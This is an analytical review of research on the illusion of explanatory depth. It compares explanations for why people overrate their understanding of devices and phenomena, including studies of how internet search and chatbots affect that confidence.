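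Even the quarter of a point may have nothing to do with mechanisms. The statements about mechanisms were harder than those about function, and people who have just struggled with a question about serotonin may feel less sure of themselves in general. Zemla and Corral partly counter this by showing that devices whose ratings differed more between the two sets of pictures also tended to differ more between the two sets of questions. The correlation was .32, which suggests that students were reconsidering particular devices. But a general loss of confidence could produce the same correlation if it mostly lowered ratings for the devices people were already least sure about. Zemla and Corral suggest a better test, which is to give people hard maths problems, unrelated to mechanisms, and see whether their ratings fall as much.

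They also gave the students puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers, so the crackers seem to cost 50 cents but actually cost 25. If people overrate their understanding of devices because they answer an easier question, those who catch themselves on such puzzles might give lower ratings. These students did so in the experiment with pictures but not in the one with true-or-false questions, so the results give the second view little support.

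This view also predicts that someone who knows a device's mechanism better than its function will rate her understanding higher when she thinks about its parts. Zemla and Corral's example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that archaeologists have studied with modern imaging while still debating exactly what it was for. This prediction is harder to test because such cases are rare, since people who know how something works can usually tell what it does.

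### Crossbows, tides and bicycles

It is hard to argue that people simply misunderstand the first question, because in the crossbow examples used in the usual training, only people who know the mechanism get high ratings. (Zemla and Corral describe the standard example as a ballpoint pen, but that example also includes a detailed mechanistic explanation.) Gaviria and Corredor even describe the first ratings as ratings of mechanistic understanding, though the instruction that Silk-Eglit and Kurtz quote doesn't mention mechanisms. Zemla and Corral accept that after such training, anyone who rates her functional understanding is wrong about her own knowledge.

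Still, the training doesn't seem to prevent that error. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz trained all their students with the examples from the 2002 studies, but the wording of the question still made a difference. Someone rating a long list of devices may stop thinking about the crossbow example well before the end. The result favours attribute substitution over a simple misreading, because people drift back to the easier question even after seeing what the scale means.

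Tides are a problem for either version, because nobody designed them for a purpose, yet people lower their ratings for tides after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil reasoned that if confusing function with mechanism caused the whole illusion, it should disappear for natural phenomena, but it did not. Ratings dropped somewhat more for devices, though the difference fell just short of significance, and they concluded that the confusion plays a small part in people's overconfidence about devices.

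Silk-Eglit and Kurtz think this confusion plays a large part in the illusion. Their experiment is better suited to showing that the confusion matters than a comparison between devices and natural phenomena, since a can opener differs from an earthquake in many ways besides having a function. But they tested only two objects, and the illusion disappeared entirely for just one of them, so the experiment doesn't show how much the confusion matters for devices in general.

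Zemla and Corral expect that their results won't extend to things like volcanoes but might extend to hearts, since people naturally explain a heart by saying that it pumps blood. A defender of the second view could go further and say that people asked about tides rate what tides do, which is come in and go out. But then "function" would cover any familiar fact about how a thing behaves, and the view would be hard to tell apart from Rozenblit and Keil's own suggestion that people confuse levels of explanation.

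Bicycles pose a different problem for the second view. Their working parts are visible, so people should find it easy to think about the mechanism and should rate their understanding lower. But Rozenblit and Keil found that people gave higher first ratings to devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts. Zemla and Corral reply that such devices also tend to have fewer parts overall, so they may really be easier to understand than a television, for example. Their picture experiment avoids this problem by showing the same device in two ways.

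That reply explains the high first ratings but not what happens afterwards. If devices with visible parts were easier to understand, people's high ratings would be accurate and should not fall when they try to explain the devices. Yet people overrate their understanding of these devices most. The possibility that unfamiliar parts lowered ratings in the picture experiment fits both results better. People looking at a stapler in six pieces see parts they have never seen before. They have known a bicycle chain since childhood, however, and may mistake recognizing it for knowing what it does.

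## The third view: people count knowledge held by others as their own

The woman with the jammed lock can get by on shallow knowledge because she can call a locksmith. According to the third view, she rates her own understanding of locks at 5 partly because locksmiths understand them, and she doesn't notice that she has counted their knowledge as her own.

Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Nathaniel Rabb call this account the community of knowledge. In *The Knowledge Illusion* (2017), Sloman and Fernbach argue, much as Keil does, that people manage by drawing on expertise outside their own heads. They add that people fail to notice where their own knowledge stops and other people's begins.

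Sloman, Patterson and Barbey (2021), in *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge*, give the example of someone who says "I know how to get to Montreal". She means that she can get to the airport and the pilots can do the rest. Her knowledge of the route includes a pointer, some awareness of where to find what she doesn't know. A pointer can be as exact as the title of a manuscript by Einstein or as vague as "some physics professor knows it". People with no idea where to look have only a placeholder, and Sloman and colleagues suspect that most of the knowledge people use consists of placeholders.

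A person's mental picture of a lock might then contain a key, a bolt and a gap between them marked "locksmiths know this part". When she rates her understanding quickly, she may not notice the gap. Sloman and colleagues call this confusion of others' knowledge with one's own the best explanation of why people overestimate what they know. They compare it to the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that other people know what we know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, by Meyers and colleagues, is more cautious and lists mistaking access to knowledge for having it as just one of several possible causes.

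### Glowing rocks and helium rain

The account is hard to test with locks, because people already know something about them and know that locksmiths exist. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, therefore invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows without a light source and a weather system that rains helium. They described each one briefly without explaining it, and told people either that scientists understood it or that scientists did not. People then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

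In the first experiment of Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), 69 people rated their own understanding of how a rock glows. Ratings averaged 2.42 among people told that scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 among those told that scientists didn't, though neither group had learned anything about how it works.

The second experiment added a case in which scientists understood the phenomenon but couldn't share their knowledge because it was a government secret. Sloman and Rabb concluded that other people's knowledge raises ratings only if it seems accessible. But the average rating for secret knowledge, 1.77, was almost exactly halfway between the averages for the other two cases. With 106 participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a weaker effect of secret knowledge.

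The other two experiments tested rival explanations. People might claim to understand something because it's embarrassing not to, or they might be rating how understandable the phenomenon is. Sloman and Rabb reasoned that in either case it should matter whether they described the phenomena as easy or hard to understand. But among 244 people, the scientists' understanding raised ratings about equally either way. In the last experiment, they shortened the descriptions and reminded 257 people that a description is not an explanation. The gap in ratings narrowed to 0.2 points but did not disappear.

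None of this shows which group's ratings changed. People may rate their own understanding higher after hearing that scientists understand a rock, or lower after hearing that scientists don't. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, tried to find out by including descriptions that didn't mention whether experts understood the phenomenon. They recruited Chinese students, partly to see whether the effect would hold in a more collectivist society, and added invented economic phenomena to the natural ones.

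| Experiment | Experts understand | Experts understand, but it's secret | Nothing said | Experts don't understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloman and Rabb, first (69 people) | 2.42 | – | – | 1.79 |
| Sloman and Rabb, second (106) | 1.93 | 1.77 | – | 1.63 |
| Sloman and Rabb, fourth (257) | 2.10 | – | – | 1.90 |
| Fullerton and colleagues (213) | 2.88 | – | 2.78 | 2.60 |

They had predicted that saying nothing about experts would produce the same ratings as saying that experts didn't understand the phenomenon. Instead, the ratings were closer to those for phenomena that experts were said to understand. Saying that experts didn't understand a phenomenon lowered ratings significantly, but saying that they did understand it didn't raise ratings significantly.

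This is a problem for the idea that understanding is contagious. Someone who lowers her rating because no geologist understands the phenomenon is making a sensible inference, and she hasn't mistaken anyone else's knowledge for her own. A defender of the account could reply that people who read about a discovery in a scientific journal assume that somebody understands it, so they already borrow that understanding when the report doesn't mention whether anyone does. That would fit the results, but the experiment can't confirm it. The students also answered much faster than the researchers had expected, and only 213 of the 322 remained in the main analysis.

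Even in the first experiment, the average rating was only 2.42, well below the 4 that stands for a partial grasp of the mechanism in the crossbow instructions. Still, the difference between conditions ranged from 0.2 to 0.63 points, and the largest difference was close to the average drop that Wilson and Marsh found for household devices. If real experts such as locksmiths raise people's ratings as much as the imaginary geologists did, this effect could account for a fair part of the illusion. But Sloman and Rabb collected ratings without asking anyone for an explanation, so they didn't measure a drop.

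### Searching the internet

In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil tested whether looking up other people's knowledge online changes how people rate their own. Some participants looked up explanations online, and then all participants rated how well they could answer a second set of questions. Questions in the experiments included why Swiss cheese has holes and how tornadoes form. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, although nothing they had looked up would help them answer the second set.

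To check whether the searchers had simply learned more, Fisher had both groups use the same web page, as WNYC's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* reports. The people who had found the page by searching still rated their knowledge higher than those who had only seen it. Searching raised people's ratings even when filters hid all the relevant results or when the questions had no answer online, such as how wheat fields affect the weather.

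Rewording the question to ask only about people's own knowledge made no difference, which suggests that they weren't including the internet in their answers. Fisher also showed people seven brain scans and asked which looked most like their own brain. Those who had been searching online favoured a more active one, which would be unlikely if they were just counting the internet.

Later experiments by a researcher named Ward tested whether this belief matched performance. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people who had used Google for a quiz predicted higher scores on a second quiz without it than people who hadn't used Google, but they did no better. This is stronger evidence of error than a high rating, because people made a prediction about their unaided performance and it was wrong.

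The original search experiments had no such check. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, scored people's explanations and also asked how confident they were in them. Each of the 166 participants answered some questions with the internet and some without. Two raters, who didn't know which answers had been written with the internet, graded them on a scale up to 7. The researchers then subtracted each grade from the participant's confidence rating, which was on a 7-point scale.

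Before writing, people's confidence exceeded their grade by an average of 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. Afterwards, the figures were 0.55 and 0.25. The differences between the two conditions are small, at less than 0.2 standard deviations. An earlier study by Pieschl found a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. The reported p-values of .031 and .035 match one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed tests would give about .06 and .07, just above the usual threshold of .05.

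Mattes and Pieschl also tested something different from Fisher. Their participants had the internet open while they wrote, so those who overrated their answers were misjudging assisted work rather than believing they could have managed alone. When the researchers showed people the grading scheme and told them to base their confidence on it, the ratings became more accurate. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from people having an easier standard in mind than the graders did.

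### Why searching raises confidence

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, again found that people who searched for explanations were more confident than people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on web pages did not account for the difference. In the last experiment, people who did no searching saw a list of search results, with the usual short previews, before reading the explanations, and they became as confident as people who had searched.

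Eliseev and Marsh suggest that the previews make the text feel familiar when people read it. Someone who has glanced at "warm air rises and meets…" and then reads a page about tornadoes may feel that she half knew it already. If they are right, she is mistaking familiarity for knowledge, as people may do with a bicycle chain, rather than confusing information on the internet with her own knowledge, as Sloman describes.

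Previews can't easily explain all of Fisher's results, since confidence also rose when filters hid everything relevant. Searching may have more than one effect. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a Duke University dissertation based on nine experiments, supports that possibility. It concludes that the effect depends on which cues people encounter while searching.

Speed appears to be one reason people become more confident in their own knowledge after using Google. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes an experiment in which Ward made Google's answers take 25 seconds to appear. People who used the slow version were no more confident than people who hadn't used Google. Google is normally so fast that the answer arrives before people have finished searching their memories, so they never find out that they didn't know it. Ward also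 had some people write down their own answers before searching, which drew their attention to what they knew themselves and also removed the effect.

### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot gives people an explanation in ready-made sentences, without a list of sources to choose from. *Doom Researching* (2026) argues, without data, that this could strengthen the search effect because the sentences resemble the user's own reasoning.

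Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested chatbots with a version of the procedure used to measure the illusion. They gave 102 university students four questions, such as how zippers work. One group asked a customised ChatGPT, which returned explanations that the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third got no explanations. The students rated how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and then rated what they had written.

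Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by an estimated 0.54 more than among the readers and 0.90 more than among the students who got nothing, presumably in points on the 7-point scale. The chatbot users also wrote shorter and less accurate explanations than the readers, according to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, the preprint about the same experiment. Both groups had received exactly the same information, so the quality of the chatbot's answers can't explain the differences between them.

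The larger drop could have two causes. Talking to the chatbot may have raised the first ratings, as the third view would predict. Or the students may have read its answers less attentively, written worse explanations, and rated them lower for that reason. In that case, some of the difference would come from learning less rather than from mistaking the chatbot's knowledge for their own. The same question would arise for programmers who ask an AI tool to explain code it has written.

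Other evidence suggests that people learn less from ready-made answers. In PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad and Yun report that people gained shallower knowledge from chatbot summaries than from ordinary web links, even when both contained the same facts. But in *Chatbot Memory*, people who discussed essay questions with a chatbot remembered the material as well as people who had browsed the web, and found the work less demanding. *Search or Chat?* (2026) criticizes most comparisons of search engines and chatbots for relying on what users say about themselves without measuring what they learned.

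Other experiments have found the opposite of what we would expect from the third view. In *Mind or Machine?*, using a search engine raised people's confidence in their own minds, but getting online information through a conversational agent did not. A more humanlike agent may even have lowered it. The researchers' explanation is that a conversation makes it clear that the knowledge belongs to someone else.

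That result is curious for a theory about other people's knowledge. If a humanlike source makes it easier to tell one's own knowledge from the source's, people should be less likely to mistake a locksmith's knowledge for their own than a search engine's. But the two chatbot experiments asked about different things. Aslanov and Felmer's students rated their ability to explain something they had just read about, while the people in *Mind or Machine?* rated their general mental abilities. A conversation about zippers could make someone overconfident about zippers without raising her opinion of her memory.

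People can also become more confident when there is no knowledge to borrow. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students became more confident after using ChatGPT even though some of its advice was wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident system stayed more confident after they stopped working with it. Feedback during the work reduced the effect but didn't remove it. This fits Sloman's account if people borrow from whatever they *believe* to be knowledgeable, but confidence could equally spread by itself.

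### What people feel they ought to know

Other people's expectations, as well as their expertise, may affect how people first rate their own understanding. A Colombian student might overrate her understanding of her country's armed conflict simply because she would be ashamed not to understand it. In studies published in 2021, Gaviria and Corredor found that ratings dropped more for social and historical topics that people thought it more socially desirable to understand. Familiarity with the topics and a general tendency to flatter oneself did not explain the link.

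Their 2024 experiment tested whether this pressure works through quick feelings or deliberate thought. Students rated their understanding of eight events in Colombian history, then explained one event and rated their understanding of it again. Half made each first rating within four seconds while holding a pattern of boxes and two nonsense syllables in memory. The others had an easier pattern to remember and no time limit.

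The illusion appeared clearly, with an average drop of 0.99 points among the 255 students analysed. But the drop was no larger for events that were supposed to be more desirable to understand, and mental load had no significant effect, either on its own or in combination with desirability.

This failure isn't decisive, because the two sets of events were poorly separated in desirability. The gap between them was less than half of what it had been in the earlier work, and the sets overlapped. Students thought it more desirable to understand the alliances between politicians and paramilitaries, a "low" topic, than the creation of the paramilitary groups, a "high" one. But when Gaviria and Corredor used each student's own desirability ratings instead, the link between desirability and overrating was still not significant. For now, the claim that people overrate their understanding of what they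 feel they ought to know rests on the 2021 studies, whose result the same researchers couldn't reproduce.

Gaviria and Corredor did find some patterns they hadn't set out to test. Students who did worse on the memory tasks showed larger drops, with correlations of about −.25 in both groups. Drops were smaller among students who did better on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and among those who had taken university courses in Colombian history. The researchers think the load increased the illusion by hurting performance on the memory tasks, but their statistical model of this effect fits the data poorly by the usual standards. Their memory score also included questions that checked whether students were paying attention, so it may partly reflect carelessness. Students who rushed through their first ratings would probably do badly on those checks and have to correct their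 ratings later.

### Can borrowed knowledge explain the drop?

The third view explains some things that the first two can't. People's ratings of how well they understand a glowing rock that nobody has seen depend on what they hear about scientists' understanding of it, even though the rock has no familiar parts to recognise and no use to confuse with its mechanism. The view can also explain why people overrate their understanding of the tides, since everyone knows that someone understands them, and of locks, even though the pins are hidden.

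Sometimes the experts don't understand either. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, distinguish the illusion of explanatory depth from the belief that the best experts understand something completely. Their examples include the bicycle, whose designers cannot explain in depth why it stays upright. Someone who feels that she understands this because engineers do may be wrong about both the engineers and herself.

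Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, much less than their understanding of mechanisms. This is a problem for the third view, because anyone can look up the capital of Peru in a second, so people who confuse access with knowledge should badly overrate how many capitals they know. Sloman could reply that a missing capital is easy to notice, because the name either comes to mind or doesn't, while a placeholder in an explanation of a lock can pass for part of the explanation. That seems plausible, but it attributes the difference to the structure of explanations, as Rozenblit and Keil already did.

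Sloman and colleagues say ratings fall because people get a "rude awakening" when a device breaks or a psychologist asks for a full explanation. The locksmith isn't in the room, so the woman has to explain the middle of the lock herself and finds that she can't. Ward's results fit this account, since people stopped counting the internet's knowledge as their own once they had written down their own answers. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, also found that explaining can bring people's ratings closer to the truth. They gave 85 people a learning tool with three modes, and the mode in which people wrote explanations for their future selves produced the closest match between perceived and actual understanding.

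But the other views predict the same discovery. Someone who had mistaken recognising the keyhole for knowing the mechanism, or had been thinking about turning the key, would also notice the gap in her knowledge when she tried to explain the lock. To show that she had been counting locksmiths' knowledge as her own, an experimenter would have to change what people believe about the experts and then ask for explanations. One group might see a short film of an old automaton and hear that several living clockmakers could explain it. Another would see the same film and hear that its maker had died without telling anyone how it worked. If people were counting the clockmakers' knowledge as their own, the first group should rate their understanding higher at first and lower their ratings more after trying to explain the automaton. Both groups should end with about the same ratings.

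## The fourth view: general overconfidence and the effect of being asked twice

The three views so far give different reasons why someone overrates her understanding of a lock. In all three, her rating later falls because she tries to explain the lock and finds out what she doesn't know about it. If that is the only reason, her rating of how well she understands how snow forms should stay the same.

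In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues found that people's ratings of their understanding also fall after they try to explain something unrelated, and that even people who explained nothing gave lower ratings the second time. On the fourth view, much of the drop therefore has little to do with the particular device being rated. People start out overrating their knowledge in general, and failing at a hard task lowers their opinion of it. Some of the drop may come from answering the same question twice.

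### Explaining a zipper and re-rating a helicopter

In the usual procedure, people re-rate only the things they have explained, so the experimenter can't see whether their other ratings have changed. Meyers and colleagues asked 240 people online to rate how well they understood six devices: a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. Each person then explained one randomly assigned device and re-rated all six.

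The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Training in one area seldom helps people in another, so a feeling of ignorance about one subject might not spread to others either. But in a 2020 study of economic opinions, they had found that people who failed to explain an economic issue gave more weight to economists' opinions on it, relative to the public's, and so did people who had instead tried to explain how a helicopter takes flight.

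Ratings fell by an average of 0.39 points for the device people had explained, t(239) = −4.62, and by 0.54 points for the five they hadn't, t(239) = −10.53. The t statistic is the average change divided by its standard error, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move such an average. It is further from zero for the unexplained devices partly because each person rated five of them, which evens out some of the noise. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that ratings fall further for things people haven't explained, because the pattern varied from device to device.

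They also asked people how similar the devices were to one another. Failing to explain a zipper gives someone more reason to doubt her understanding of sewing machines than of pianos. Yet similarity made no difference to the size of the drop. This test was weak, though, because every pair's average similarity rating fell between 3.31 and 4.13 out of 5, and because people judged general resemblance rather than whether the devices work in similar ways.

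The first experiment had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that explaining had caused any of this. People might think harder the second time. The second experiment, with 327 people, therefore included a re-rating control group, who rated twice but explained nothing in between. Instead, they copied out a dull description of a bedroom, shown as an image so that they had to type it.

The copiers' ratings fell too, by 0.19 points, t(171) = −5.63. Among people who explained a device, ratings fell by 0.36 points for that device, t(155) = −3.92, and by 0.44 points for the others, t(155) = −7.08.

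The third experiment, with 264 people, kept this design but replaced four of the devices, so that people rated a zipper, a speedometer, how snow forms, how earthquakes occur, how legal immigration affects the US job market, and how trade with China affects the average American. Their ratings fell by 0.21 points for the item they explained (t(118) = −1.76, p = .040) and by 0.42 points for the other five (t(118) = −6.11).

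| Experiment | Thing explained | Things not explained | Copied text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | – |
| Second (327) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Third (264) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

*Average drop in ratings, in points on a 7-point scale*

In the second experiment, ratings fell by 0.36 points after people gave an explanation. More than half of that drop also appeared in people who had copied out a paragraph about a bedroom instead. The usual procedure has no such comparison group, so an experimenter using it alone would have attributed the whole drop to the explanation.

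After subtracting the drop in the copiers' ratings, the evidence that explaining a device lowers its own rating is weak. In the second experiment, ratings for the explained device fell further than the copiers' ratings, but the difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test, t(198.18) = 1.69, p = .046, and a two-tailed test would give about .09. In the third experiment, the gap was 0.06 points, about half the standard error of the explained drop alone, so it could easily be chance. The evidence that explaining lowers ratings for other things is stronger. In the second experiment, those ratings fell by 0.25 points more than the copiers' did, t(240.95) = 3.53, p < .001, and the gap was about as large in the third.

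More people seem to have dropped out when they had to write an explanation. The third experiment ended with 119 explainers and 145 copiers. If the least reflective people gave up, the remaining explainers might have been unusually willing to revise their ratings. Meyers and colleagues reply that the third experiment had more uneven groups but smaller drops in ratings than the other experiment, the opposite of what this would predict. The reply helps, but the two experiments also asked about different things, which could also explain the smaller drops.

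The copiers' drop of 0.19 may not apply to other studies. According to Meyers and colleagues, earlier control conditions usually produced no drop. Their own design differed in that people re-rated all six items together on one page. People also generally don't lower their ratings for recipes, as they should if re-rating always lowered ratings. Still, when Wilson and Marsh found a drop of 0.69 points for household devices in 2023, they had no group that rated twice without explaining, so it is unknown how much of that drop would have occurred anyway.

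### Merely thinking about an explanation

Roeder and Nelson had already asked people to re-rate things they hadn't explained, in three experiments described in an unpublished 2015 manuscript. Meyers and colleagues learned of the manuscript after finishing their own, similar experiments. In Roeder and Nelson's work, people who explained how a national flat tax might work then gave lower ratings for their understanding of how to introduce merit-based pay for teachers. The results were mixed on whether explaining something lowers its rating more than explaining something else does. Every group explained something, so some of the drop may have come from re-rating.

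In his Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate*, Roeder (2016) drew the broader conclusion that a single process inflates people's ratings, whatever the subject. Julianne Wilson, a psychologist at Lehigh University who ran her own experiments on the question, is not convinced by most of this work. She notes that in Roeder's first experiment, ratings fell less for unexplained items than for explained ones. Some of his later experiments included a procedure, although knowledge of procedures had shown no illusion to begin with, and a device mentioned in the results of the last experiment is missing from the description of its method.

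Roeder also found that ratings fall after difficult explanations but not after easy ones. People rate themselves twice in both cases, so this is evidence against the idea that ratings fall only because people are asked again. The finding fits the idea that failure lowers confidence, but it also fits the first view, because someone who gives an easy explanation has few gaps to discover.

Johnson, Murphy and Messer (2016), in *Reflecting on Explanatory Ability*, found that people rated their understanding lower after thinking briefly about how well they could explain something, without explaining it. Wilson reports that writing the explanation out had a larger effect. One of the experiments used both simple devices, such as Velcro and reading glasses, and complex ones, such as a vacuum cleaner and a computer mouse. Complexity made little difference to how far ratings fell when people wrote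 explanations, but people who only reflected lowered their ratings more for the complex devices.

So a person can lower her rating without failing at anything. If she thinks about what a full explanation of a vacuum cleaner would involve, she may see at once that she couldn't give one. Some of the people who copied out the description of the bedroom may have done this. They had already rated six devices and read instructions about explaining each step, and they then had several minutes of dull typing in which to reconsider. If so, the drop in their ratings isn't entirely an artefact, because some of it may come from people correcting a hasty answer, which is what the drop is supposed to measure.

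### One illusion or many?

Meyers and colleagues offer two models of why trying to explain a zipper would lower someone's rating of how well they understand snow. In the linked illusions model, people have a separate illusion about each thing, but the illusions are connected, so exposing one exposes the others. In the general overconfidence model, people have a single inflated opinion of their own knowledge, which raises all their ratings. Failing to explain the zipper lowers that opinion, and every rating falls with it.

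The experiments can't separate these models, because both predict the observed fall in ratings for everything on the list. Similarity didn't matter, which slightly favours general overconfidence, since one might expect linked illusions to be more closely linked between similar things. But the links could depend on something else, such as how often a person has had to explain the things.

Everything on the list in the 2023 experiments was something people might have an illusion about, so a better test would include knowledge that people already judge well. Suppose people rate how many capital cities they know, fail to explain a zipper, and then rate their knowledge of capitals again. If illusions are linked, the rating for capitals should stay the same, since people have hardly any illusion about capitals to expose. If people have lost confidence in their knowledge generally, it should fall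 along with their other ratings.

*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, Ethan Meyers's doctoral thesis (2024), partly carries out such a test and reports six preregistered experiments. People lowered their ratings for familiar film plots after trying to explain them, but not for common procedures. Rozenblit and Keil had found a much smaller drop for film plots. When Meyers added procedures to the design of the second and third experiments, the illusion disappeared for everything.

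Neither model predicts that last result. If failing to explain a zipper lowers a person's confidence in her knowledge, it's hard to see why including a recipe on the list would prevent that drop. Perhaps people who rate a zipper alongside a familiar recipe notice the contrast and give the zipper a lower first rating, leaving less room for it to fall. Or perhaps those who had to explain a procedure did it well and stayed confident. The drop seems to depend on what else is on the list, so experimenters should be careful about comparing its size across studies that used different lists.

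Meyers favours a third model, in which explaining has two effects. People temporarily notice the gaps in their knowledge of what they explained, and they also feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

His main evidence for the more specific effect comes from the quality of the explanations, which he had ChatGPT score. People whose first rating was high compared with the quality of their explanation lowered that rating more, but their ratings for other things didn't follow the same pattern. We would expect this if people notice how badly a particular explanation has gone. It's also one of the few results in this area that compares ratings with anything outside the person's own judgement. But some of the correlation may be arithmetic, because the gap between rating and quality and the drop in rating are both calculated from the first rating. A person who happened to click 6 instead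 of 5 would increase both.

Under the model, explaining a zipper could also affect the zipper rating in particular, even if that rating fell no further on average than the others. People who expected to explain it well and couldn't would lower their ratings a lot, while people who found they knew more than they had thought might raise theirs, and neither change would be visible in the average.

### Six explanations in a row

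Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, used a procedure closer to the original to test whether lower ratings spread to devices people hadn't explained. They gave students the crossbow training and had them rate twelve household devices. Each student then explained six of the devices, re-rating each one straight after explaining it, and afterwards re-rated the other six one at a time. Half the students explained the can opener, piano keys, toilet, zipper, spray bottle and freezer, and the other half explained the remaining six, which included a toaster and a printer. This kept differences between the devices from producing the result.

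Among the 69 students in the analysis, the average rating for all twelve devices fell from 4.12 to 3.40, F(1, 823) = 200.3, p < .001. (The F statistic compares a difference with the variation expected by chance.) Initial ratings were about equal for the two sets of devices, but the students lowered their ratings more for the devices they had not explained, F(1, 823) = 14.56, p < .001. Calculated from the published averages, the drops were about 0.54 points for explained devices and 0.90 for unexplained ones.

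Wilson and Marsh suggest that the students overgeneralized. After struggling to explain six devices, they assumed they understood the others even less. In Johnson and colleagues' study, people who only reflected lowered their ratings less than people who wrote explanations. Wilson and Marsh think this is because the reflectors had never experienced a failure.

However, "overgeneralized" implies that the students ended up rating the unexplained devices too low, and nobody tested what they knew about them.

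The order of the ratings may also account for the difference. The students re-rated their first explained device after one attempt at explaining and their last after six, so they had made an average of 3.5 attempts when they re-rated an explained device. They re-rated every unexplained device after all six. Suppose each attempt lowered their confidence in all twelve devices by 0.15 points. The explained devices would then fall by 3.5 × 0.15, or about 0.53 points, and the unexplained ones by 6 × 0.15, or 0.90. These are almost exactly the drops that Wilson and Marsh found.

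The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because 0.15 was chosen to fit the figure for the unexplained devices. Only the other figure tests the idea, and other assumptions could produce it too. The existing data could provide another test. Students explained the devices in random order, so if the idea is right, a student's rating of the device she explained sixth should have dropped further, on average, than her rating of the one she explained first. If she loses confidence only in the device she has just tried to explain, the order shouldn't matter.

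A later experiment would avoid the problem by mixing the two kinds of device, so that a student might explain a zipper, re-rate it, and then re-rate a toaster she hadn't explained. Some students should also copy out text six times instead of explaining devices. Wilson considers such a group irrelevant because she wanted to compare explained devices with unexplained ones, and she treats the explained ones as the control. That comparison can show that ratings fell further for unexplained devices, but not how far they would have fallen if the student hadn't explained anything, because each student rated all twelve devices twice.

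Students who wrote worse explanations again lowered their ratings more. Each student estimated what percentage of the possible information she had given about a device. For every ten percentage points lower this estimate was, her rating for that device fell by about another 0.36 points. It also fell by about another 0.08 points for each fewer causal link that research assistants counted in her explanation. But none of the measures of quality clearly predicted how far students lowered their ratings for devices they hadn't explained.

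This fits the two-effects model well. How badly a student explained a zipper affected her rating for the zipper, while her other ratings seem to have fallen regardless of how well she did. But with only 69 students, and each student's quality scores averaged over six explanations, the study could easily have missed a weaker link between explanation quality and the other ratings. The share of information that students thought they had produced was fairly close to being a significant predictor of the drop for unexplained devices (p = .075).

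### A week later

If people rate their understanding lower only briefly after failing to explain a zipper, the drop may not matter much outside the laboratory. Wilson therefore ran a second experiment in which students came back after seven to ten days. Of the 143 she recruited, 133 completed both visits.

On the first visit, the students rated the same twelve devices, then explained and re-rated six of them. On the second visit they rated eighteen, including six new ones, such as a bicycle, a fireplace and a washing machine. Wilson told them not to try to remember their earlier answers. They then explained nine of the devices and re-rated all eighteen. Between visits, 22 students had looked up at least one of the devices, and Wilson removed their second-visit ratings for those devices.

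When the students returned, their ratings for the devices they had explained were higher than at the end of the first visit but still well below their starting level. This partial recovery is less certain than the remaining drop. It was significant in the best-fitting statistical model (p = .010) but not in a simpler one (p = .067).

The students rated all the devices about equally low at the start of the second visit, whether or not they had explained them before:

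| What students did with the device on the first visit | Rating at start of second visit | Rating after explaining it on second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Rated and explained it | 3.13 | 2.93 |
| Only rated it | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Did not see it | 2.91 | 2.82 |

Wilson concludes that the students' modesty lasted and spread to devices they hadn't seen earlier in the experiment. The equal ratings for the first two groups support this. If students remembered only that they couldn't explain a zipper, their ratings for devices they hadn't explained should have been higher.

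The ratings of the new devices are harder to interpret, because every student who gave them had already been through the first visit. Perhaps students would have given fireplaces and humidifiers about a 3 in any case. Wilson could have found out by having a fresh group of students rate all eighteen devices. If that group gave the new devices an average of 4 rather than 3, the first visit had probably lowered the returning students' ratings.

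The new devices were also the only ones whose ratings didn't fall significantly after students explained them on the second visit. Wilson suggests that these ratings were already too low to fall much further. But the ratings for devices that students had rated once before without explaining started only slightly higher, at 3.04, and still fell by 0.34 points. Wilson's explanation is therefore unlikely, unless the new devices happened to be ones that the students could explain unusually well.

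On the second visit, students could also guess that they would have to write explanations. A student who expects to justify her rating may give a lower one to be safe, even if her opinion of her own understanding has gone back to what it was. To separate lasting insight from caution, Wilson could have told some students truthfully that they wouldn't have to explain anything this time.

The greater drop for unexplained devices also did not appear on the second visit, when ratings of explained and unexplained devices fell by about the same amount, from an overall average of 3.01 to 2.82. This counts against the idea that ratings of unexplained devices always fall further, and against the idea that each attempt at explaining takes 0.15 points off every rating. The second idea would predict a larger drop for the unexplained devices, because the students again re-rated them last. If each attempt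 lowers people's confidence, the effect must fade once they are used to failing.

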